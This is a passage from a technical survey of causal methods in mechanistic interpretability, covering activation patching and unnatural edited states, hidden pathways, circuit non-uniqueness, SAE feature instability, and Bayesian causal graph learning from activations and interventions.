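Grant and colleagues also measured how far three methods move activations in Llama models:

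- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions.
- SAE reconstruction replaces the activation with the SAE's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new axes for the activation space so that a few of them carry a chosen variable, and then patches the values along those axes.

Grant and colleagues compared the edited states with the natural states they were meant to imitate, using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural states. In the SAE test, no feature was changed, so the result reflects only the reconstruction error, which the edit formula above leaves in place. Grant and colleagues stress that the distances do not make the methods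 invalid.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some unnatural states are harmless. If the next weight matrix W maps the unnatural part v of a state h + v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so v doesn't affect that matrix's output. Similarly, v is harmless if it doesn't change the final output of the network after the edit, provided that the claim concerns only that output and not the intermediate steps.

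Divergence is "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small example. A state has four numbers (a, b, c, d), and the next layer has three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive. Each answer has two natural states, and the edit adds the mean of the A states minus the mean of the B states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

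| State | a, b, c, d | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the A states | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

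The edit turns both B states into A. In the first case it works only through u₃, which is zero on every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would conclude she had found the direction the network uses to tell A from B.

A hidden pathway can also be inactive in some contexts and active in others. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a context signal to the network. The edited first B state does not give C when the signal is weak, but it does when the signal is between 0.75 and 1, even though no natural state gives C in that range. Tests in only one kind of context would miss this.

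Their proposed remedy is an extra term in the training of DAS, the counterfactual latent loss:

L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the edited state and h* is the average of natural states in which the variables have the values the edit was meant to produce. With a small weight on this term, DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy while its edited states moved closer to natural ones. In simulated data, a version of the loss reduced the distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007. It also made the learned directions work better on classes not used in training.

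Being close to an average of natural states is not always enough, though. In the table, the mean of the A states has a sum of zero, so the network does not answer A. A loss that pulled edited states towards this mean would favour a state that the network never produces. Mean ablation has the same weakness. Grant and colleagues say that reducing the distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it, and they leave open how to tell which divergences are harmful.

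### Distance is a poor warning sign

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural states can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

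Liu and Chen scored each warning sign by how often it ranked a success that worked through a planted pathway above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On a task about pronouns, two standard measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that interventions through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention was enough to change the decision through a planted pathway, while the network's own mechanism often needed a larger one.

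This is a problem for software that judges patches by their distance from natural activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, flags a patched activation that is more than two standard units from the natural ones, and labels it pernicious if the patch also has a sizeable effect on the output. Patching a genuine mediator can easily meet both conditions, while a patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism but stays close to natural states would not be flagged.

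Similarity measures can also be hard to interpret. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports cosines above 0.99 between its edited activations and the originals. But 90% of natural pairs in that study had cosines between 0.997 and 1, so an edit with a cosine of 0.992 would be unusual even though it exceeds 0.99.

After the edit, Liu and Chen's own test restricts each later neuron to the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the margin disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. When each neuron stayed in its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also accounts for combinations scored higher on both tasks in all three of these models, reaching 0.73 to 0.85 except on the pronoun task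 in Qwen2.5-7B, where it was still no better than chance (0.48).

### No data where the edit lands

A causal graph learned from natural activations can go wrong at these states in three ways. The first is that the new value is outside the observed range, as with Yavuz's neurons. Suppose we fit a Gaussian process to a neuron whose activation stays near 2.53. Under the kernel described earlier, the prior correlation between the function's values at 2.53 and at 0 is

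exp(−2.53² / 2θ²)

With a length scale θ of 0.5, this is about 0.000003, so the data provide almost no information about zero and the model relies on its prior there. With θ = 5, it is 0.88, and the model extrapolates to zero with some confidence. Activations that vary by only about 0.12 contain little information about which length scale is right, so the prior largely determines the prediction.

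The second is that each value is ordinary but the combination is new. Statisticians who estimate effects from observational data usually assume positivity, which Ghassami and Shpitser state as the condition that every treatment value has a positive probability at every value of the background variables. The French and German features violate this condition, and a kernel with one term per parent hides the violation. Suppose that the output is 0 with neither feature active, 1 with only the French one and 1 with only the German one. If a sum of two functions, one per feature, fits these three points exactly, it must give 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 when both features are active. With almost no noise, the model's uncertainty about this prediction is close to zero, although no prompt has activated both features. A kernel with interactions between parents would give a more uncertain prediction.

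A third problem is that the edit changes more than the graph's variable. In the graph, do(Z = v) changes only Z and whatever Z causes, but the actual edit also shifts every feature whose encoder row overlaps with d, including features that nobody measured. An investigator could partly correct for this by running the encoder on the edited vector and setting all measured features in the graph to their new values at once. The correction would still omit unmeasured features and the SAE's error. The full simulation of Giudice and colleagues could in principle handle this joint intervention.

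More prompts of the same kind do not solve any of these problems, which remain even if the graph has every arrow right.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it has on another input, called the source. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies this to any set of features of a hidden vector. For one SAE feature, this means setting v in the edit formula to the feature's activation on the source prompt. This is the same operation as the activation patching described earlier.

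This solves the range problem, because the network does produce the value v. It also makes the question precise, because the source prompt determines which change the feature is supposed to mediate. The resulting state is natural if the feature varies independently of everything that stays fixed, as in the box-shaped sets above. An investigator can partly check this by looking for real prompts that produce the new combination of values. Using pairs of prompts that differ in a single word helps, because less of the surrounding state then conflicts with the patched value.

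It does not solve the problem of combinations. Grant and colleagues give the example of a layer that computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural input. These two always cancel, so the answer depends only on h₃ and h₄. Take a target state (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and a source state (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Patching only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with y = −1. The patch reproduces the source's answer exactly, using a natural value, although h₂ makes no net difference on any natural input. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. Patching h₁ and h₂ together would avoid the error here, since the two would cancel again.

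Swapping more of the network generally makes the state more natural and the result less informative. If we replace the whole layer at every token position, the later layers compute exactly what they would have computed on the source prompt, so we learn nothing about individual features. Replacing the whole vector at one position is an intermediate case, because the vector itself is natural but later attention heads combine it with vectors at other positions, which come from a different prompt. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) distinguishes states that inputs can produce from those that arise only when an intervention recombines parts of several runs.

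Evidence suggests that standard versions of these interventions seldom succeed by pushing single neurons out of range. In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found that out-of-range activity contributed more than a typical natural margin to at most 0.8% of successful full-vector patches, mean-difference patches and DAS interventions. For full-vector patches, the figure was zero in every model and task. But when they barred DAS from the most important directions, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B depended on out-of-range activity.

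These low figures cover only one kind of hidden pathway. With planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their values was unnatural. Unnatural combinations are the main risk of interchange interventions.

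## Is there one correct set of mediating features?

For a given prompt change, edit and output measure, a feature's indirect effect is a single number that should be reproducible. But researchers usually want a short list of features, or a small graph, that explains a behaviour. If several lists pass the same tests, there is more than one correct set of mediating features, and a method that returns one of them with high confidence is misleading.

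### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation here consists of an algorithm made of logic gates and the neurons that carry out each gate.

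They first searched for circuits that give the correct answer on every input when run without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with gates. For example, a neuron whose activations are 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 is an OR gate if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2. A labelling is valid if each neuron's value follows from the values of the neurons that feed it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

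Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could act as each intermediate gate. They tested the matches with interchange interventions, in which swapping the neurons' activations between inputs had to change the network's output exactly as swapping the gate's value would change the algorithm's. They found 159 ways of matching gates to neurons that passed perfectly, with some for each algorithm. Direct intervention therefore did not settle which algorithm the network uses.

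As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

These numbers probably overstate the disagreement. A circuit that works and the same circuit with an idle connection added count as two circuits, although nobody would call them rival theories. XOR also has only four input combinations, so many different circuits can fit them all. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which might narrow the choice further. But nobody can enumerate the explanations in such a model,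 and a larger network also has more places to put each gate. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Subsets that flip an answer

An exhaustive search is possible in a language model if one first picks a small group of neurons. Yavuz, whose experiment on capital cities found neurons that mattered only when set to zero, ran a second experiment with two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the model often answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

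For every question, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. He counted an answer as flipped when the intermediate answer's logit exceeded the correct answer's.

| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Size of smallest flipping subset | Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6, median 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8, median 2 | 7 of 10 |
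| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7, median 2 | 7 of 8 |

A simpler explanation than duplicate mechanisms also fits the last column. Suppose patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5, and the effects add up. If the margin is 2.8, patching any six neurons flips the answer, so the group splits into two halves that each suffice. If the margin is 3.2, a flip takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap, so the group can't be split this way even though the neurons do the same thing in both cases.

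The real effects were roughly additive. A model that adds up the neurons' separate effects and rescales the total had a typical R² of 0.84 to 0.90. Several neurons therefore each seem to carry part of the signal. A causal graph can represent this with an arrow from each of them, and all the arrows are correct together. The answer stops being unique only when we look for the smallest set of neurons that crosses a threshold.

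If the additive explanation is right, disjoint subsets should be more common when the model is less confident. Yavuz found them for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He calls the result exploratory because he chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data and the two groups contain different questions. He also did not generate text to check that both disjoint subsets change the answer.

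Each group of neurons was also specific to its question. Patching a group typically lowered the margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size on the question the group came from, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 times on other two-step questions.

### Two analysts, two circuits

Even when one mechanism exists, analysts may describe it differently. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform indirect object identification, and measured how much the result depended on choices a competent analyst could defend, such as the type of ablation, the measure of success and the threshold for keeping an edge. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is small, medium or large.

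Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) described a large circuit in early layers, and the next (28.5%) described a small circuit in late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their combined edges. Much of the difference between statements was about size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, 27.1% of pairs still differed on the layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

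Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They kept the search method and task fixed and varied only how common the words in the prompts were. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

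These circuits also looked different, but in the largest model most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. Circuits for different frequencies shared 36.6% of their combined edges on average, while circuits from separate runs at the same frequency shared only 38.5%.

To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges that appeared at only one frequency to the edges found in every condition. The added edges improved accuracy at other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as at their own. In the four larger models, the edges found in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The edges found in every condition recovered only 14% to 71% across the five models, so keeping only those edges discards others that the behaviour needs.

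They also checked that their tests can detect separate mechanisms by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The tests detected the difference between the two mechanisms.

Mahale argues that the circuits in his study cannot be different descriptions of one mechanism, because they get different prompts right. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015. This low kappa is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. A third of the circuits had just 10 of the network's 32,491 edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. Since they did not perform the task, they reveal little about how the network does it. Accurate circuits can also have a low kappa. If two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and make unrelated mistakes, they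 agree on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of zero, even if they use the same mechanism whenever they succeed.

Bayat Makou and colleagues first checked that their circuits performed the task, so their study is better evidence about the network than Mahale's, which is better evidence about what an analyst would report. Some of the disagreement Mahale found is legitimate, because zeroing a component and patching it measure different effects. But standardising the measure of success, the setting that mattered most, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement.

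In both studies the variables were attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which are the same for every analyst. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of SAE features vary in the same way. In those circuits, the variables themselves can also differ between analysts.

### Another seed, another dictionary

An SAE can learn many different dictionaries, depending on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. They matched the features of each pair one to one and counted two matched features as shared if their encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between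 SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

Larger dictionaries tend to have a smaller share of matching features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of features with a dictionary of 512, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAE also had twice as many features active at a time.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The fourfold difference roughly compensated for unstable features being active less often. More training reduced the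 unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

Together, the unstable features span nearly the same part of the activation space in every SAE, so they are not just noise, but each SAE divides that space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial data set where 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but the directions they learned within it usually differed from one SAE to another.

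Such a disagreement can change a causal graph. Suppose that p and q are two coordinates of such a plane, that they vary independently with equal variance, and that a later feature is C = p + q. For simplicity, let features take negative values. One SAE learns p and q as its features. Another learns

r = (p + q)/√2 and s = (p − q)/√2

so that C = √2 r. The first graph has two mediators and the second has one, since s has no effect on C. With enough prompts, both posteriors would be nearly certain. Neither is wrong about its own variables, and they agree about any edit to the residual stream. If someone raises p by 1, for example, r also rises by 1/√2 and both graphs predict that C rises by 1.

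Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing features that reappear across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from such features without losing reconstruction quality. SAEs trained with the older penalty on activation size are also more stable (under 1% of their features are unstable), but they reconstruct the activations less accurately.

### Features that never fire

A feature can have the right direction and still be useless as a variable. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model whose 22 well-represented features were known. For each true feature, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest direction and counted the true feature as recovered if their cosine was at least 0.9. Bal also checked whether the SAE feature activated when the true feature was present.

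The abstract's failure rate of up to 77% among recovered features is too high. It comes from the first run of a deliberately poor SAE, in which 17 of the 22 matched SAE features never became active, but only one of those 17 had passed the cosine test. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 3 of 18 recovered features were inactive in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one. In a small test on a published GPT-2 SAE, with a looser cutoff of 0.5, one of seven features was inactive.

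Both failures in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999. They arose because the toy model stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. If an SAE feature has a pre-activation of 3 for one member of the pair, it has about −3 for the other, which the encoder turns into zero. Bal's matching ignored the sign and kept only the closest direction, so it may have overlooked a second SAE feature that pointed in the right direction.

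An inactive feature can still work well for editing. Pushing the activations opposite to its direction strongly changed the intended output and barely changed the others. But in a table of activations, its column is zero whenever the true feature is present, so a graph learned from that table would miss the true feature's effect. If the true feature influenced two other variables, it would be a hidden common cause of both.

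### What a posterior cannot doubt

A Bayesian method assigns each graph a probability conditional on both the data and the feature dictionary, P(G | data, dictionary). This probability can represent uncertainty about which variables in the dictionary cause which others, for example when two features predict the output equally well.

Such ties can be misleading when the features are redundant. Suppose two features have the same activation on every prompt, and the output is the larger of the two. The true causal graph has an arrow from each feature to the output. But a graph with either arrow alone fits the data equally well and is simpler, so most of the posterior goes to the two one-arrow graphs, and each arrow gets a probability of about one half. The method treats these graphs as competing explanations, at most one of which is correct, although the network uses both features.

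Averaging over graphs does not show that a different dictionary would have given different variables. Nor can the posteriors from several dictionaries be weighted by how well each dictionary fits, because their marginal likelihoods are densities over different variables and so are not comparable. Halving the scale of one feature doubles its density for every prompt, so with 1,000 prompts the likelihood rises by a factor of about 10³⁰¹, although neither the network nor the quality of the explanation has changed.

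Putting the features of both SAEs into one graph does not work well either. In the example above, r is an exact function of p and q, so the data cannot show whether C depends on r or on p and q. A prior that penalises arrows would favour r, because it needs only one arrow into C instead of two. It is also impossible to change r while holding p and q fixed.

### Learning the variables and the graph together

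Causal representation learning tries to infer the variables themselves. Chen, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, prove when this is possible for a linear model. They use data from several environments, which for a language model could be different kinds of text. In environment k, with slightly simplified notation,

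y = Bₖ y + eₖ

x = H y

Here x is the measured activation vector, y contains the unknown features, Bₖ contains the strengths of the arrows between them, and eₖ is noise. The arrows and the matrix H are the same in every environment, but the strengths and the noise can differ. Chen and colleagues assume that:

- the graph is acyclic and the number of features is known;
- the noise terms are independent, and at most one is Gaussian;
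- H has full column rank, so x determines y;
- there are at least as many environments as features, and the strengths vary enough between them.

The method then recovers the graph exactly, apart from the names of the features, but it does not always recover the features themselves. If A is a parent of B, and every child of B is also a child of A, the method can determine B only up to an added multiple of A.

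For example, in a graph with arrows A → B, B → C and A → C, where C = B + 3A plus noise, replacing B with B′ = B + 2A gives C = B′ + A plus the same noise. The arrows are unchanged, so there is no reason to prefer B to B′. In the chain A → B → C, the same replacement turns C = B into C = B′ − 2A, which needs an extra arrow from A to C, so the method can rule it out. A feature with parents but no children can always be mixed with its parents in this way without changing the arrows.

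Interventions give stronger guarantees. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that, when H is linear, intervening once on each feature to cut it off from its causes is enough to recover the graph and every feature, up to scale and order. If the interventions alter a feature's mechanism but leave its causes connected, each feature may remain mixed with all its ancestors. In a network, though, setting one feature alone requires knowing its direction, which the method is supposed to find.

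These guarantees do not cover ordinary SAE dictionaries. H can have full column rank only if there are no more features than coordinates, but the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained have 16,384 features for 768 coordinates. Even with only 768 features, the guarantees would require 768 sufficiently different kinds of text.

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* has the same limit on the number of features, but uses the order of the tokens instead of separate environments. Its basic theorem recovers the features only up to mixing by an arbitrary invertible matrix. Individual features become identifiable if each one either affects no other feature at the same token or affects at least one that no other feature affects. Two features that both affect only a third violate this condition. Under the weaker condition that features form separate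 groups with no arrows between groups at the same token, the method recovers each group's subspace but not the individual features in it.

Chen and colleagues also tried their method on six language models, using the final hidden states for news, fairy tales and plain texts. They set the method to find three features, which they matched to a story's background, condition and ending, and expected an arrow from each part to every later one. According to their table, the method found 15 of the 18 expected arrows, including all three in three of the models. But the expected graph joins every pair of features, so the test could not show whether the method adds arrows between features that should be unconnected. The expected arrows also describe how the parts of a story relate, whereas the three features all come from the same hidden state, where none of them is an input to another.

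## What does inferring a graph add to intervening directly?

An investigator can find out what a feature does on a particular prompt by patching it, without a causal graph. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a component's effect is exact for a given prompt and replacement value. The result has no sampling error. It also doesn't depend on faithfulness or on the absence of hidden causes, because a run of the network includes every feature, measured or not.

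Screening many features also takes little compute, because gradients give an estimate of every feature's effect from one forward and one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues used such estimates to select sets of features. On new prompts, ablating these sets had larger average effects than ablating sets selected by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients.

Interventions can also measure the arrows in the graph. Patching an earlier feature and recording the later ones gives its total effect on each of them. Repeating the patch while holding the features in between at their original values gives the direct effect. For 20 features, measuring the total effects takes 20 patched runs per prompt. Someone who only wants to know how a few dozen features affect one another on a fixed set of prompts is therefore better off measuring those effects directly. Inferring a graph can be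 worthwhile only for effects that researchers have not measured or cannot measure.

### What a patch is evidence for

Joshi and colleagues argue that the evidence for an interpretability claim should come from the right rung of Pearl's ladder, which sorts causal questions by the evidence they require. Their example is refusal:

| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does an activation predict refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer |
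| Intervention | Does setting the activation change how often the model refuses? | The edit changes refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Which edit would have made it refuse? | That edit would have worked in this forward pass |

According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers often have evidence from one rung of the causal ladder but make a claim that belongs on a higher one. If a description of an SAE feature predicts when the feature activates on new text, that shows an association, but readers may take it to establish which concept the feature represents. If ablating a circuit changes a behaviour, that establishes the effect of the ablation on those prompts, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms for the behaviour.

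They also call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is too pessimistic for a specified edit to a network, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the edit. It is harder to find an edit that would have worked among all the possible ones, and to predict its effect on other prompts.

A graph learned from recorded activations predicts the effects of interventions from observational data alone, so its predictions rely on assumptions. Data from patches reduces that reliance.

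### The average over prompts

Patching an edge measures its exact effect on one prompt, but most claims are about a whole class of prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured how much each edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small varies between prompts, and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. For effects estimated with edge attribution patching, a fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

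They conclude that a component's effect is a "volatile random variable" rather than a fixed property. But averaging over prompts greatly reduces this volatility, and it doesn't require a graph. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the 95% interval is about ±10% for an average over 100 prompts and about ±3% for an average over 1,000.

The circuits were much less stable than such averages, because a circuit search turns each score into a decision to keep or drop an edge. Méloux and colleagues resampled each data set 100 times and repeated the search each time. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.561 for resampled data, 0.790 for new data sets of the same type and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. These averages are not fully comparable, because they did not paraphrase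 the prompts for one of their three tasks, subject–verb agreement.

Changing the method had a larger effect. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two ways of estimating the scores gave circuits of nine and six edges that shared only one edge, an overlap of 0.071. This is weak evidence of two different mechanisms because the circuits are small and neither explains the model's behaviour. Both disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

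Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuit searches should return a posterior over graphs, and regard their resampled circuits as a first approximation to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly recommends starting with a prior over explanations and updating it as evidence accumulates. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) also suggests adapting Bayesian structure learning to data that include recorded activations and ablations.

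A posterior would have to separate uncertainty about an average from real differences between prompts. Suppose that patching a feature changes the output by 2 on half of all prompts and by 0 on the rest. With more prompts, the interval for the average narrows around 1, although the effect is not 1 on any prompt. A causal model could predict the effect on a new prompt from that prompt's activations if it included a second feature that is active only on the prompts where the effect is 2, and if its equations allowed the two features to interact.

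A researcher who only wants error bars can use simpler methods than inferring a graph. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives uncertainty estimates for direct interventions, and these estimates remain valid when the researcher keeps checking the results and uses them to decide what to test next.

### Combinations nobody has tested

The number of possible joint interventions grows quickly with the number of features changed at once. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At 1,000 forward passes per second, which is plausible for a small model, testing every pair on 200 prompts would take 28 hours, and testing every triple would take more than a year.

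The effects of patching components one at a time do not determine the effect of patching them together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Gong and colleagues found that ablating GPT-2's three name movers and eight backup heads together lowers the margin by 1.30, while their single effects sum to only 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the sum was approximately equal to the joint effect.

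One common reason the effects of single interventions do not add up is that one variable acts partly through another, and a graph can predict when this will happen. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) gives a linear example in which raising X₁ by 1 raises the outcome by 1.49. If the experimenter also sets X₂, the contribution of X₁ falls to 0.99, because the other 0.50 passes through X₂ and setting X₂ blocks that path. Adding the two single effects would count the path twice. A graph with the correct arrows and strengths avoids this double counting without any joint experiment.

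Inferring a graph does not help when features interact within a single equation, unless the data reveal the interaction. *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* (2020) shows that, with hidden common causes and unrestricted equations, observations and single-variable experiments cannot identify the effects of intervening on several variables at once. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) proves that the same data can identify these effects if the outcome is a sum with a separate term for each variable. But this assumption rules out backup features, whose effect on the outcome depends on whether another feature is disabled.

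One can also search for important combinations without a graph. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) scores each attention head by how likely it is to belong to the set that matters. It draws sets of heads according to these scores, intervenes on each set, and adjusts the scores to favour sets with larger effects. The sets start large, to cover many heads quickly, and shrink until the results are informative about individual heads. This method finds sets with large effects, whereas a causal model would have to predict the effect of any set.

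Interactions also depend on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their pure and by their total indirect effects, which differ only when heads interact with the rest of the network. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the paired prompts differ in one word. It was 0.15 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts differed more. If a study uses only near-identical prompts, single effects may add up well, leaving little for a graph to improve.

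### When only recordings exist

If an investigator has recorded activations but cannot run the network, for example because its developer shared recordings but not the weights, she cannot measure effects directly. Inference is then her only option, but the evidence for it is weakest in this case.

Guo and colleagues' proof about edits in directions where the prompts never vary applied to their own test data. Each group had at most eleven prompts with the same task, answer and length, so the differences between them covered at most ten dimensions out of thousands. Nearly all of the typical edit lay outside these dimensions. More prompts would cover more dimensions.

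She could not check her predictions either. The best available evidence would come from testing the same method on a similar network that somebody can run.

### How patches enter the score

The Bayesian score can combine recordings and patches in one data set. *Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data* (Cooper and Yoo, 2013, originally published in 1999) replaces a variable's factor in the likelihood with 1 for each sample in which an experimenter set that variable, because its value there is no evidence about its usual causes. The other variables keep their factors. The score is still a product of local scores, but each variable's local score uses only the samples in which nobody set that variable. These can include samples in which somebody set its parents, since the variable's equation is the same either way.

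No amount of observation could put the earlier pair of linear Gaussian variables in order, but interventions can help distinguish X → Y from Y → X. Suppose that the experimenter sets X = 2 and then measures Y = 1.6. Under X → Y, Y has mean 1.6 and variance 0.36, so the density of the measurement is 0.66. Under Y → X, setting X does not affect Y, which still has mean 0 and variance 1, so the density is 0.11. One experiment therefore favours X → Y by six to one, and ten would typically favour it by about two million to one. If we had kept the factor for X, both graphs would have given the same density, and the experiment could not have distinguished them.

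Cooper and Yoo tested the score on data simulated from the Alarm network. For 29 pairs of variables in which one causes the other and no third variable causes both, they predicted the distribution of one variable after an experimenter sets the other. The table gives the average error in the predicted probabilities.

| Experimental samples | Observational samples | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.047 |
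| 50 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 300 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.019 |

Adding 300 observations to 50 experiments helped slightly more than adding 450 experiments. This is valuable in medicine, where records are plentiful and trials are expensive. In a network, a patched run takes about as much compute as an ordinary one, so there is much less reason to substitute observations for experiments.

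Recordings can also make estimates worse if there are hidden common causes. In the earlier example, the slope of Y on A is 0.91, although patching A has no effect on Y. Suppose the investigator adds runs in which A takes its value from another prompt chosen at random. With 100 recordings and 100 patched runs, a single regression on all the data gives a slope of 0.45, which is wrong for both kinds of data. With 10,000 recordings and 100 patched runs, the slope is 0.90, almost the same as without the patched runs. Fitting the two kinds of data separately would reveal the conflict.

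The standard score also ignores the main advantage of experimenting on a network, which is that the same prompt can be run with and without a patch. Suppose that a patch raises the output by 0.2 on every prompt. One such pair of runs shows this exactly, but the score treats the two runs as independent samples. If the output's residual has a standard deviation of 1, detecting the effect reliably would then take about 400 patched and 400 unpatched prompts. Scoring the difference between the two runs avoids this because the part of the residual that comes from the prompt cancels, at least if it does not depend on the patched feature. A Gaussian process can use such differences, since the difference between two of its values is also Gaussian.

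### Choosing the next patch

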